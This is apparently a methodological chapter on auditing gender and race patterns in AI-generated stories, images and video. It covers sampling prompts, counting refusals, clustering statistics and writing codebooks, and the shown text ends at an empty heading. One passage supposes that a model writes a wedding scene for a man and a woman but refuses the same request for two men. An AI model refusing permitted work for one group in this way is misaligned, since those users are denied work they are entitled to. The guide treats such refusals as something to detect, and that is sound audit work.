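*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports one such collection. By 11 October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American election advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81% of the videos and 88% of the spending. More than 70% of the videos didn't disclose the use of AI.

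No complete list of AI-made advertisements exists. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published when the count stood at 164, describes finding ads through news reports, searches for AI disclaimers, and flags from the group's own coders that its team then confirmed. The group calls the total an undercount because viewers often can't tell whether an ad used AI. The search methods may also affect the percentages. Searching for disclaimers finds ads that have one, which would make disclosure look more common than it is, and news reports tend to cover controversial ads. All three methods could miss a video that uses AI only to replace stock footage of a handshake.

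Unlike outputs that an auditor elicits from a model, published ads come with spending data that can be used to weight them. In September, 69% of the ads had no disclaimer, but those ads accounted for 78% of the spending. Spending is a rough guide to how often an ad runs, so undisclosed AI was probably more common in what voters saw than in the list of ads.

But the campaign videos reveal little about any model's defaults. One ad for Ken Paxton, a Republican Senate candidate, showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon, a detail the campaign presumably requested in the prompt.

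Images on social media raise the same difficulty, though less obviously. *Amplification of conventional female gender displays and reinforcement of Asian stereotypes* (2025) analysed how AI images from a public Facebook group represented women. Chun (2023), in *Pygmalion and Waifu*, appears to describe an early stage of that work. Chun collected more than 12,000 images in one week from a group with over half a million members, took a random selection and coded the 221 images with female characters. Of these, 77.4% showed poses or gestures of the kinds that the sociologist Erving Goffman had identified in advertisements, such as a tilted head or a bent knee. Chun expected users to choose to post images that followed these conventions.

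Such choices can greatly change a share. Suppose that a quarter of the images a model generates show a woman in one of Goffman's poses, and users are three times as likely to post those as the rest. Half of the posted images will then show the pose. Researchers can't calculate the original share from the posted images without knowing what users discarded or what they asked for. Chun's collection also covered a run of consecutive days, the sampling method that performed worst in Riffe and colleagues' study, so a contest or trend in the group that week could have affected the whole sample.

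Some collections of published images are not meant to represent a population. For *The illusion of reality*, Miskolczi selected 12 Facebook pages to cover a wide range of themes, from rural nostalgia to everyday tragedies, and added pages until no new types of image appeared. This works for drawing up a list of categories, but it can't show how common each category is, because Miskolczi deliberately kept any one theme from dominating.

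### Collecting the outputs

With the population defined and the prompts written, an auditor still has many chances to spoil the sample during collection.

Each request should go into a new conversation. A chatbot's output depends on earlier messages in the conversation, so someone who asks for 200 love stories in one conversation may get a more varied set than 200 separate users would. Wang and colleagues also used a fresh browser profile for each trial and switched off chat history and memory. They used the same subscription plan for all their accounts with a given company, since companies may give different customers different models.

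Auditors should normally keep the default settings, because the usual aim is to describe what people get when they change nothing. Wang and colleagues instead turned off web search and other tools wherever they could, which made sense for comparing two ways to access a model, but an auditor of the product should leave the tools on. Auditors should report the settings they choose. The reporting checklist in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) has an entry for the access route, the exact name and version of the API, and whether the prompts shared a conversation.

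In some image products, a language model rewrites the prompt before the image model receives it, and users may never see this step. For example, "a nurse" might become "a middle-aged Latina nurse in blue scrubs in a sunlit ward". An audit of the product should include the effects of this rewriting, which is part of the product. An auditor who wants to explain a pattern also needs the rewritten text. If nine in ten rewritten prompts specify a woman, the gender balance of the images comes mostly from the rewriting. The auditor should save the rewritten prompt with the image whenever the product displays or returns it.

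The order of requests matters when collection takes time. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 requests in three hours, a rate at which 2,000 outputs take 40 hours. If an auditor runs all the romances on Monday and all the thrillers on Tuesday, and the company updates the model overnight, the effect of the update will look like a difference between genres. Shuffling the prompts prevents this. An auditor can also repeat the whole set in several waves, some weeks apart, as Weinmann and colleagues did, to see whether a pattern lasts. The waves should use identical prompts, and the auditor should report each wave separately before combining them.

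### Refusals as missing data

Models don't refuse requests at random. Gillespie's three prompts about a love story, a disapproving family and discrimination at work produced 598 of 600 possible responses. His other two prompts, one of which was about a fight between a white man and a black man, produced 356 out of about 400. If nearly all of the missing responses were to the fight prompt, the tools refused it about one time in five. The fights in the sample may have been milder than the ones the tools refused to write.

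It is better to set the number of requests in advance and record every result, including refusals, error messages and answers that change the subject, than to keep asking until the model complies. Repeating requests until they succeed fills the quota but hides the refusals and over-represents content the model produces readily.

The auditor can then calculate how much the refusals could matter. Let *r* be the share of requests that the model refused, and *p* the share of delivered outputs with some feature, such as a male aggressor. If the model had answered every request, the feature's share would lie between *p*(1 − *r*), where none of the missing outputs has it, and *p*(1 − *r*) + *r*, where all of them do. With 20% refusals and the feature in 60% of the delivered outputs, the range runs from 48% to 68%, so the auditor could not be sure that more than half of all outputs would have the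 feature. With 2% refusals, the range is 58.8% to 60.8%, and the refusals make a negligible difference.

Refusals can also be a finding. If a model writes a wedding night scene for a man and a woman but refuses the same request for two men, the stories it writes may all be unobjectionable even though one group of users gets no story. An auditor can only detect this by counting refusals separately for each version of the prompt.

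### Users who get different answers

Fresh sessions with memory switched off represent a user the chatbot has no information about. For many real users, though, the assistant may have stored their name, their job and last month's conversations, and even a single message can reveal something about its writer. Gillespie worried that his signed-in account had influenced his results, and the companies' assistants now store far more about their users than they did then.

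To study this, Abeliuk and colleagues propose keeping the request the same and changing only the signals about who is asking, such as names, writing style or dialect, and direct statements like "I go to church". The auditor can keep the request's exact wording when varying names or statements, but varying dialect changes the wording, so only the meaning can stay the same.

They tried the method with names from Chile, where both first names and surnames can suggest social class. They used 118 profiles and began each request with "My name is" in Spanish and the name, then asked for advice. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. The clearest were in employment advice. GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to people with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. Qwen-2.5, a small Chinese model, wrote more positively to people with low-status names, by 0.37 standard deviations.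 The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone.

The employment result needs further testing, because the researchers singled it out from nine areas and didn't correct for the number of comparisons across areas, models and measures. They also used the API, without a system prompt or any stored memory, so the experiment can't show how a consumer product treats someone after storing a year of their conversations. Even so, two models gave opposite results, so testing one model isn't enough to establish which people others favour.

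For an audit of stories or images, user profiles can be another stratum. The auditor runs the full set of prompts with no profile, then repeats a random subset with several different profiles. The results should be reported separately for each profile, because an average across profiles can mislead. Suppose a chatbot wrote queer love stories for every user it inferred to be gay and for nobody else. The overall share of queer love stories might closely match the share of gay people in the population, but most users would never receive one.

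## Deciding how many prompts and outputs are needed

An auditor who plans to collect 2,000 stories about doctors could send a model 40 prompts 50 times each or 400 prompts five times each. Both plans require the same amount of coding, but one can give far more precise results than the other, depending on what the auditor wants to know.

To learn what the model does with one particular prompt, such as a request for a story about a surgeon on a night shift, an auditor can repeat that prompt. Fifty repeats give a rough estimate of how often the surgeon is a woman, and 5,000 give an estimate accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Measuring how the model portrays doctors across a population of prompts requires more distinct prompts, because even 5,000 stories about this surgeon provide no information about how the model portrays a village doctor in a romance.

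Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured what happens when researchers confuse the two questions. They gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times. The simplest calculation, which treats one model's 495 runs as independent, gave an interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on those 99.

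Television researchers have to choose between sampling more programmes and sampling more episodes of each. Manganello, Franzini and Jordan (2008), in *Sampling television programs for content analysis of sex on TV*, asked how many episodes are enough, but extra episodes can't make up for too few programmes. For *Tobacco and Alcohol on Television*, Keller-Hamilton, Muff and colleagues (2018) coded nine episodes of each of 20 shows popular with teenage boys in Ohio. Five of the shows were rated TV-14. Across nine episodes, *Impractical Jokers* had 10 references to alcohol and *American Dad* had 107. The estimated rate for TV-14 shows was 20.9 references an hour, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3 to 69.2. The researchers suggest that nine episodes per show may have been too few. More episodes would give a more accurate picture of each show, but the TV-14 estimate would still be based on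 only five shows.

How far any rule of thumb applies also depends on how much the material varies. Lacy, Riffe and colleagues found that nine constructed weeks were an efficient sample for five years of a daily newspaper, provided the variables don't have large variances.

### The design effect

Outputs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information. The design effect measures this loss. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the statistician Leslie Kish with proposing it in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters.

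Suppose an auditor sends *k* prompts *m* times each and codes every story 1 if the doctor is a woman and 0 otherwise. The codes vary partly because some prompts lead to women more often than others, which gives a between-prompt variance, σ_b². They also vary because the same prompt can produce a woman one time and a man the next, which gives a within-prompt variance, σ_w². The similarity of outputs within a prompt, ρ, is the between-prompt share of the total variance σ²:

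ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

The average of *m* stories from one prompt has variance σ_b² + σ_w²/*m*, because repeats average out only the within-prompt part. Averaging over *k* independently chosen prompts divides this by *k*. Replacing σ_b² with ρσ² and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)σ² gives:

variance of the overall share = (σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that *km* independent stories would have, and the bracket is the design effect. Dividing the number of stories by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent stories that would be equally informative. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

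For 2,000 stories, with ρ = 0.3 and women making up about half of the doctors, the results are:

| Plan | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin for the population of prompts | Margin for these prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 prompts, 50 repeats | 15.7 | 127 | ±8.7 points | ±1.8 points |
| 400 prompts, 5 repeats | 2.2 | 909 | ±3.3 points | ±1.8 points |
| 2,000 prompts, no repeats | 1.0 | 2,000 | ±2.2 points | ±1.8 points |

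An auditor who ignored the clustering would report ±2.2 points for all three plans.

More repeats would hardly help the 40-prompt plan. Outputs from one prompt count as at most 1/ρ independent outputs, however many an auditor collects. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the same limit to repeated ratings by an AI model. At ρ = 0.3, the limit is 3.3 independent outputs per prompt, or 133 for 40 prompts. The first ten outputs per prompt already give an effective sample size of 108, so the plan's other 1,600 stories add only 19.

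Modal generation, a model's tendency to return the most typical answer nearly every time, pushes ρ towards 1 when the typical answer differs between prompts. If every surgeon is a man and every paediatrician is a woman, a second story from either prompt adds no information about gender. The within-prompt variance is zero, ρ is 1 and the 40 prompts have an effective sample size of 40, with a margin of error of about 15.5 percentage points. This is a realistic concern because two of the four models in *Generating the Modal Worker* gave every worker in the typical occupation the same gender. That study generated 10,000 profiles per occupation with three models but only 1,000 with DeepSeek, which mattered little because the regressions were weighted by the 41 occupations rather than by the number of profiles.

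Output can be repetitive even when ρ is low. If a model made the doctor a man in 97% of stories for every prompt, ρ would be zero because the rate wouldn't vary between prompts.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A prompt that produces a female doctor 40% of the time at the default temperature might never produce one at the lowest setting. The repeats would agree perfectly, but they wouldn't reflect the outputs that users see. Lowering the temperature can also increase the differences between prompts, which repeats can't reduce. In Miller's example with true/false questions, removing the randomness triples the variance between questions.

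Measured values of ρ vary widely. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) sent four models 120 prompts such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?" and repeated each five times. Żatuchin, who works for the company Rankfor.AI, recorded whether each answer named a person. With ρ at 0.258 and 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from Google's Gemini models for flattery and undue agreement. ρ was 0.171, and the effective sample size was about 1,716. The median ρ was 0.74 for Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. None of these studies measured who appears in stories, so an auditor of stories shouldn't assume that any of these figures applies.

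### Intervals that keep prompts together

One way to calculate a correct margin of error is to use clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity of outputs in the same group. Miller found that clustered standard errors were about three times as large as ordinary ones on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage.

A clustered bootstrap estimates the interval by simulation instead. For an audit of 40 prompts, a computer draws 40 prompts at random, returning each to the pool after drawing it, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all 50 outputs of every prompt it draws and calculates the share of women. After a few thousand rounds, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these shares. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole clusters in this way. Drawing 2,000 individual stories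 would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent. If the auditor stratified the prompts by genre or language, the computer should draw separately within each stratum.

Before running either calculation, the auditor has to decide what counts as a separate prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups a prompt, its paraphrases and all their outputs into one cluster, so five wordings of the same request count as one prompt. The earlier plan for auditing nurses has 90 combinations, but an auditor who wants to generalise beyond its three topics has to treat each topic as a cluster, which leaves only three clusters. The plan would be better with many more topics and fewer wordings of each.

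Prompts that an auditor writes in response to earlier outputs also belong in one group. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who issues a hundred probes, adapting each to the last result, has run one trial. Elhosary's chains of counter prompts fit this description.

Both methods need a reasonable number of clusters. With too few, clustered standard errors are too small, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. This matters for claims about AI models in general, because each model is then a cluster and few audits test 50 models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on the normal distribution also fail on small clustered tests, and that a Bayesian model with a separate success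 rate for each group did better.

Correcting for clustering may change only some of an audit's findings. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested how models answered 116 survey questions for 2,700 biographical profiles, then recalculated its standard errors with clustering by both question and profile. The large effect of a profile's ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

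An audit report should give the number of prompts and outputs, and count results in the same unit throughout. Kaur criticises the published documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 on this point. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive responses, but the four cases were prompts, so readers can't work out what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

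### Categories that never appear

A bootstrap doesn't help when a category never appears in the sample, because every resample also contains zero cases and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The auditor can instead work out how common the category could be and still be absent from the sample.

If a category appears in none of *n* independent outputs, the 95% upper bound on its true share is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If the true share is *p*, the probability that all *n* outputs lack the category is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 64 images from one prompt include no women, the true share for that prompt could still be nearly 5%. Kaur calculates a bound of 0.57% for no cases in 520 outputs.

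The rule also helps with planning. To support the claim that fewer than 1 in 100 stories about a nurse mention that the nurse has a disability, an auditor needs at least 299 independent stories with no such mention. If one story does mention it, the requirement rises to 473, so it is wise to plan for more. Comparing two rare shares takes far more data. Kaur estimates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would require about 3,700 independent prompts for each model, even with only an 80% chance of detecting it and a test in one direction.

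Gillespie's single queer love story in 198 is strong evidence by this standard. If 5% of the stories that the tools wrote for this prompt had been queer, a sample of 198 would contain one or none about 0.04% of the time. The 95% upper bound on the rate is about 2.4%. Both figures assume that the stories are independent. This is plausible when each request starts a new conversation, but stored responses or a chatbot's memory of the user could make them dependent. The bound applies only to this prompt, and the rate might differ for another request for a love story.

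When an audit uses many prompts, counting every output as an independent trial can make an absence look more certain than it is. Suppose that 2,000 love stories from 40 prompts include no queer couples. If all the stories are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of queer couples. But if 5% of the prompts people might write always lead to a queer couple and the rest never do, a random selection of 40 prompts would miss all of the first kind 13% of the time. Generating more stories from each prompt would not change that. A cautious auditor can treat each prompt as a single trial, which gives an upper bound of 3/40, or 7.5%. With 400 prompts, the bound is 0.75%.

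The appropriate bound usually lies between these extremes and depends on ρ. When every code is zero, the auditor can't estimate ρ, so they have to assume a value, perhaps from a similar category that did appear, and should state it. Kaur recommends reporting the ordinary bound alongside one from a model that allows for clustering, such as the beta-binomial, in which each prompt has its own rate. Kaur also warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for the bound, because that formula requires a count of independent trials.

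### Running a pilot and dividing the budget

A pilot with two outputs per prompt is enough for a first estimate of ρ. Suppose that an auditor sends 60 prompts twice each and that half of all the doctors are women. If the prompts made no difference, the two doctors from a prompt would differ in gender half the time. If they differ for 21 of the 60 prompts, or 35%, then ρ is 1 − 0.35/0.50 = 0.3. For an overall share *p* and a disagreement rate *d*, the formula is:

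ρ = 1 − *d* / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

By chance, the pilot could easily have produced 15 or 27 disagreements, which would have put ρ at 0.5 or 0.1, so it is safer to plan with a value somewhat above the estimate. Zhou and colleagues predicted ρ for half of their problems from two or three runs on the other half, with an average error of about 0.1. The auditor should also estimate ρ separately for each variable that will test a claim, because outputs from the same prompt may nearly all show a doctor of the same gender but vary in the doctor's age.

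The best number of repeats then depends on costs. If more prompts cost nothing extra, one output for each is the most precise plan. But an auditor has to write prompts, check them and perhaps translate them. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most efficient number of repeats, which in terms of ρ is:

*m* = √[((1 − ρ) / ρ) × (cost of a prompt / cost of an output)]

The cost of an output includes coding it, which for stories usually takes far more effort than generating them. Suppose that a prompt takes 40 minutes to prepare, a story takes four minutes to code and ρ is 0.3. The formula gives 4.8 repeats. A budget of 200 hours would buy any of these plans:

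| Repeats per prompt | Prompts | Stories | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 | 272 | 272 | ±5.9 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 455 | ±4.6 points |
| 10 | 150 | 1,500 | 405 | ±4.9 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 159 | ±7.8 points |

The plan with the most stories is the least precise. Five and ten repeats give almost the same margin, so the auditor doesn't need to know the costs exactly. Even if the formula gives a single output, a few repeats are useful because ρ can't be estimated without them. For image generators, *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) recommends at least three seeds, the random starting points for an image. Scores from two single seeds correlated at only 0.62, while averages over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83.

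Studies of other tasks also favour varying prompts over repeating them. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) simulated ways of dividing a fixed number of requests in surveys where AI models play the respondents. Adding variations of the prompt nearly always gave more statistical power than adding repeats or respondents. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used a pilot of 30 questions from a general-knowledge test to plan the rest of its budget. The plan used all the available questions before adding new wordings. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following this plan.

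Generating several outputs per prompt helps more when an audit compares two models, or two versions of a prompt, on matched material. Subtracting one result from the other removes the prompt's shared influence, so the randomness of individual outputs makes up more of the remaining error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this randomness was usually larger than the remaining variation between questions. On a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for a significant result when Wang ignored the matching, and by 8 when he compared them problem by problem. When he also averaged many answers to each problem, the required difference fell to between 2 and 4 points. An auditor who changes only "man" to "woman" in each prompt, as Chakraborty and colleagues did, could benefit in the same way.

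Matched comparisons still need enough pairs. Żatuchin asked nine questions in both English and a local language and collected 180 answers in each. The models named a person in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. A gap this large would almost never occur by chance if all 360 answers were independent. After allowing for clustering within prompts, however, the *p*-value was 0.074, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

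## Writing a codebook for images and video

A codebook sets rules for coding each image, so that different coders record the same things. For generated images of nurses, it might specify whom to code when the picture also shows a doctor and two patients, what counts as smiling, and how to tell whether the nurse is working or just standing beside equipment. Auditors don't have to write a codebook from scratch, because they can adapt a scheme for television advertisements that researchers have reused and revised for half a century.

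### A scheme for television advertisements

Leslie McArthur and Beth Resko published the scheme in 1975 with a study of 199 American advertisements. They chose up to two adults in each advertisement as central figures and recorded six things about each one:

- **Credibility:** does the figure use the product, or speak as an authority who knows the facts about it?
- **Role:** does a relationship define the figure (wife, parent, boyfriend), or an independent position (worker, professional, celebrity)?
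- **Location:** is the figure at home, at work, in a shop or elsewhere?
- **Argument:** does the figure give a scientific argument for the product, a non-scientific one or none?
- **Reward:** what does the product bring, such as a family's approval or saved time?
- **Product:** what type of product is it?

The gap was especially wide for credibility, with 70% of the male central figures being authorities, compared with 14% of the female ones. *Gender representations and portrayal of adults in children's television advertising* (Chitra and Senthilkumar, 2023) reports that more than 60 later studies built on the scheme.

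Changing one codebook definition can make a replication hard to compare with the original study. Dauria (1979), in *The Portrayal of Men and Women in American Television Commercials*, coded 154 advertisements from October 1978. Men were 49% of his central figures, down from 57% in McArthur and Resko's original study. His advertisements were newer and came from different hours of the day, but he had also changed the definition of a central figure. He had asked for the original codebook several times and never received it. When McArthur and Resko couldn't tell which two people were most central, they coded one man and one woman, which pulls the result towards an even split whatever the advertisements contain. Dauria dropped that rule and coded only the people he considered the focus of the advertisement, which left more to his judgment. Because both the advertisements and the definition changed,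 we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall from 57% to 49%.

In a larger study, *Gender-Role Portrayals in Television Advertising Across the Globe*, Matthes, Prieler and Adam (2016) analyzed 1,755 advertisements collected from 13 countries in May 2014, mostly from the leading private channels in prime time. Women were 50.7% of the primary characters, so counting faces alone would have missed the differences in voice-overs, products and settings. Men supplied 61.8% of the voice-overs and women 32%, with both sexes heard in the rest. Women appeared more often than men in advertisements for toiletries and cleaning products in nearly every country, and significantly more often at home in seven of the 13.

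Coding variables of this kind doesn't always reveal gender differences. *Gender stereotypes in original digital video advertising* examined 324 award-winning online videos and found no significant link between gender and any of ten attributes, including role, setting and argument, although the central figures were more often men. Award winners aren't typical advertisements, but the result suggests that coders can use these categories to record equal portrayals.

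For still images, auditors can keep the credibility, role and location categories with some rewording. Argument and reward depend on speech or a plot, and a picture of a nurse usually has neither. Auditors can redefine product as the object that a person holds or uses.

### Goffman's categories of pose

The advertising scheme doesn't cover how people hold their bodies. Erving Goffman, whose conventions Chun looked for in images from Facebook, described them in *Gender Advertisements* (1976). Five of his categories translate into things that a coder can see:

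| Goffman's category | What he noticed in advertisements | A possible code for generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size | Men are taller or placed higher than women | Whose head is higher in the frame |
| Feminine touch | Women's fingers stroke or trace objects instead of gripping them | Hand grips the object, rests on it or barely touches it |
| Function ranking | A man directs the task and a woman assists | Who performs the task and who watches |
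| Ritualisation of subordination | Women lie down, bend a knee or tilt the head | Standing, sitting or lying; head upright or tilted |
| Licensed withdrawal | A woman's attention drifts away from the scene | Gaze at the task, a person, the camera or elsewhere |

Goffman's remaining category concerns the arrangement of families. The third column deliberately leaves out his interpretation because two coders can agree that a head is tilted but disagree about whether the tilt expresses subordination. That disagreement belongs in the discussion of the results.

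A codebook needs to define even "tilted head", or coders will mix heads pitched downward with heads leaning towards one shoulder. *Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023), one of the first large audits of this kind, examined 15,300 images of 153 occupations from OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The women smiled more often than the men and more often had their heads pitched downward. Other researchers measure the sideways lean, which is called head canting.

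Each pose also needs its own column, and coders should record it for men as well as women. Chun counted Goffman's conventions only in images with female characters. Without the same count for men, a reader can't tell whether those poses were feminine or just common in AI-generated portraits.

### People, scenes and whole items

A codebook has to state the unit of analysis for each variable, and one image often contains several units, which researchers nest. The National Television Violence Study, a large American project of the 1990s, coded violence at three levels: the violent interaction between a perpetrator and a target, the scene, and the whole programme. Coders can tell who hit whom from the punch itself, but they need the rest of the scene to see whether anyone suffered or faced punishment, and the whole programme to judge whether the story condemned the violence.

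In *Representation of Gender in South African Television Advertising*, Luyt coded 2,885 advertisements broadcast in 2003 at two levels. He recorded the setting, product and narrator for each advertisement, and the gender, age, race and social class of the main person on screen. For generated images, an auditor can keep one table with a row per image and another with a row per person, linked by an image number.

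The result can depend on whether the auditor averages over images or counts people. Suppose that one image shows ten male doctors and another shows one female doctor. Women are half of the doctors by the first method and 9% by the second. Either figure may be useful, but the auditor should state in the audit plan which one will test the claim. People in the same image also tend to resemble each other, so the auditor has to treat them as a cluster, like outputs from the same prompt.

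An image generator can complicate the choice of unit by putting more than one panel in an image. In *DebiasPI*, Bonna, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked DALL·E 3 to illustrate headlines about career success. In one experiment, 93 of the 200 images had two panels, showing a person before and after success. The two panels were supposed to show the same person, but in 14 images the skin tone differed between them, always changing from darker to lighter. In the illustration for "From School Janitor to Esteemed School Superintendent", the janitor was black and the superintendent was white.

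The team's codebook includes questions about "the subject in the image", which only fit images with one subject. A coder who follows it literally has to pick one panel when an image has several, so the coding misses the most striking pattern in the set. Adding the panel as a level between the person and the image preserves that pattern.

Auditors should also code near-identical outputs separately. Advertising researchers, including Dauria and Matthes et al., often discard repeated advertisements. Luyt kept them because viewers see them repeatedly. With generated images, repetition comes from the model, so discarding duplicates would make its output look more varied than it is.

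### Rules for categories

The categories of a variable should be exhaustive, so that every case fits one of them, and exclusive, so that no case fits two, though both requirements are harder to meet than they sound.

Most codebooks include an "other" code to make their categories exhaustive. Dauria also used it for unknown cases, and 86 of his 211 locations ended up in it. Those 86 could include both unlisted places, such as beaches or aeroplanes, and blank studio walls that could be anywhere. Three separate codes would be better: "other" when the coder can see the answer but it isn't on the list, "cannot tell" when the evidence is missing, and "not applicable" when the question doesn't arise.

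The share of unclear cases can differ between groups. Luyt's coders recorded the setting as "other/unclear" for 38.8% of the women and 11.9% of the men. Including these cases, 23.0% of the women and 14.2% of the men appeared indoors at home. Excluding them, the shares rise to 37.5% and 16.1%, a much wider gap. An auditor should report both calculations and the number of unclear cases, since nobody knows which settings the women in the unclear cases would have been coded under.

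Categories stop being mutually exclusive when one question covers two things. In Boston University's *AI-Generated News Headline Image Codebook*, which Bonna and colleagues used, coders choose one race from a list. The codebook defines "Black or African American" by origins in Africa and "Latino" by origins in Latin America, so a black Brazilian fits both. The list includes an option for two or more races, but coders may disagree on when to use it. Splitting the question in two or writing a rule on which category takes priority would solve the problem.

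Generated people are also hard to code because they have no identity apart from the picture. The Boston University codebook handles this well for gender. Coders record "perceived gender" and can choose "unable to distinguish gender", and a note explains that the answers represent only the annotator's view. Other definitions include things a picture can't show, such as self-identification for "Indigenous" and gaining weight easily for one body type. Race and age have no "cannot tell" option, so a coder has to guess the age of someone seen from behind.

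Entries for generated images should refer to visible presentation. For gender, the codes could be "presented as a woman", "presented as a man", "ambiguous presentation" and "cannot see". The last two need to be separate because an androgynous nurse in full view is a finding about what the model depicts, while the gender presentation of a nurse whose head is outside the frame is missing data.

Race is harder to code because appearance is a poor guide to it. The Boston University codebook also has coders match skin tone to a printed scale of ten shades, grouped as light, medium and dark. Matching a shade is easier for coders than judging ancestry. Software can also measure skin tone, though it makes errors too. If the claim concerns perceived race, the entry should specify whose perception counts, such as that of viewers in the United States.

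Coders should work without seeing the prompt. Bonna and colleagues had their annotators take the person's occupation from the headline instead of the image, which was reasonable for sorting their material by theme. In an audit, the same rule would lead coders to record a property of the prompt as a finding about the output. The image may not match even an explicit prompt. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) found that 5% of DALL-E 2's images showed the opposite gender from the one in the prompt.

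### Four entries for generated images

With these rules, four of the advertising variables could become the following entries for an audit of generated nurses.

| Variable and codes | Definition | Example | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Central figure:** one person, several, none | The person whose visible body covers the largest area. People on posters and screens don't count. | A nurse in the foreground with two patients far behind: code the nurse | Two nurses of about equal size: code both, whatever their gender |
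| **Expertise** (from credibility): acts as expert, receives help, neither, cannot tell | An expert explains, examines, treats or operates equipment | A nurse points out a reading on a monitor to a colleague: acts as expert | A nurse holds a stethoscope and looks at the camera: neither, because holding a tool isn't using it |
| **Role:** work, family, both, neither, cannot tell | Work clothes or a badge indicate work. Affectionate contact or a household chore indicates family. | A person in scrubs writes notes: work | A person in scrubs cuddles a baby: both, without guessing whether the baby is a patient |
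| **Location:** home, workplace, other indoor place, outdoors, plain background, cannot tell | The place that the surrounding objects indicate, ignoring clothes | A bed beside a monitor and a curtain rail: workplace | A uniformed nurse treats someone in a living room: home, although the nurse is at work |

Under the entry for location, coders ignore clothes. If they used a uniform to decide that a blurred room was a hospital, part of any association the audit found between uniforms and hospitals would come from the codebook. For the same reason, coders ignore the background when they code role.

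The option "both" in the entry for role prevents a problem Dauria encountered. One advertisement showed a woman coaching a girls' baseball team, then at home with her daughter, explaining the benefits of a brand of bread. If coders could assign only one role per person, they would have to leave out one of hers.

Besides the table, the codebook should include several sample images for each code, including borderline ones, and explain each decision. The Boston University codebook uses photographs of politicians and other public figures as examples. Generated images from the same models would suit an audit better, since coders will have to deal with the same odd lighting, fused hands and half-finished faces. The auditor should take these examples from outside the final sample.

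### What video adds

Video entries need rules about time. Luyt defined the main person as the one on screen longest, with a minimum of five seconds. A setting counted only if it lasted at least half of the advertisement, and the main narrator was the voice heard longest. Hands and other body parts didn't count unless they clearly belonged to an identifiable actor.

Fixed minimums suit advertisements of similar length. A five-second minimum would be 63% of an eight-second generated clip, so a clip that cut between a nurse and a doctor might have no main person. A minimum share of the clip, such as a third, works for any length. The half-time rule for settings has a similar weakness, because it can leave a clip that moves through three rooms with no setting. Auditors can divide such clips into shots and code the setting of each one.

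Voices need their own rows in the codebook. Matthes and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of men and women on screen but about twice as many male voice-overs as female ones, a difference coders would miss with the sound off. A voice has no visible location, and Chitra and Senthilkumar coded the location of every voice-over as "unknown" when they applied the McArthur and Resko scheme to 189 advertisements on Indian children's channels. In their sample, more than half of the male central figures were voices, compared with under a quarter of the female ones.

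That choice affected the results for location. Of all the central figures, 12.2% of the men and 16.5% of the women were outdoors or at work. Among only the figures on screen, the published percentages imply that the share was higher for men, at 17 of 60 (28%) compared with 22 of 103 women (21%), although these numbers are small. Chitra and Senthilkumar advise caution about the location result, partly because of the unlocated voices. "Not applicable" would have been a better code than "unknown" because it shows that voices should be left out of the percentage.

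A generator may also change a character's face, age or skin tone between shots in a clip, as DALL·E 3 did between panels. The codebook should specify how to decide whether two shots show the same character, for example by clothing and position in the story, and should require coders to record the character's appearance in each shot. Otherwise, a character whose skin changes from dark to light will get only one skin tone code.

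Some entries are easier to code from video because it shows movement. A still image may show a nurse's hand near a drip, while a video shows whether the nurse adjusts it. Coders can therefore record who starts an action, who receives it and whether anyone finishes it. They will usually need to watch each video several times, perhaps once for the people, once for the actions and once for the sound.

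### An audit of 1,344 portraits

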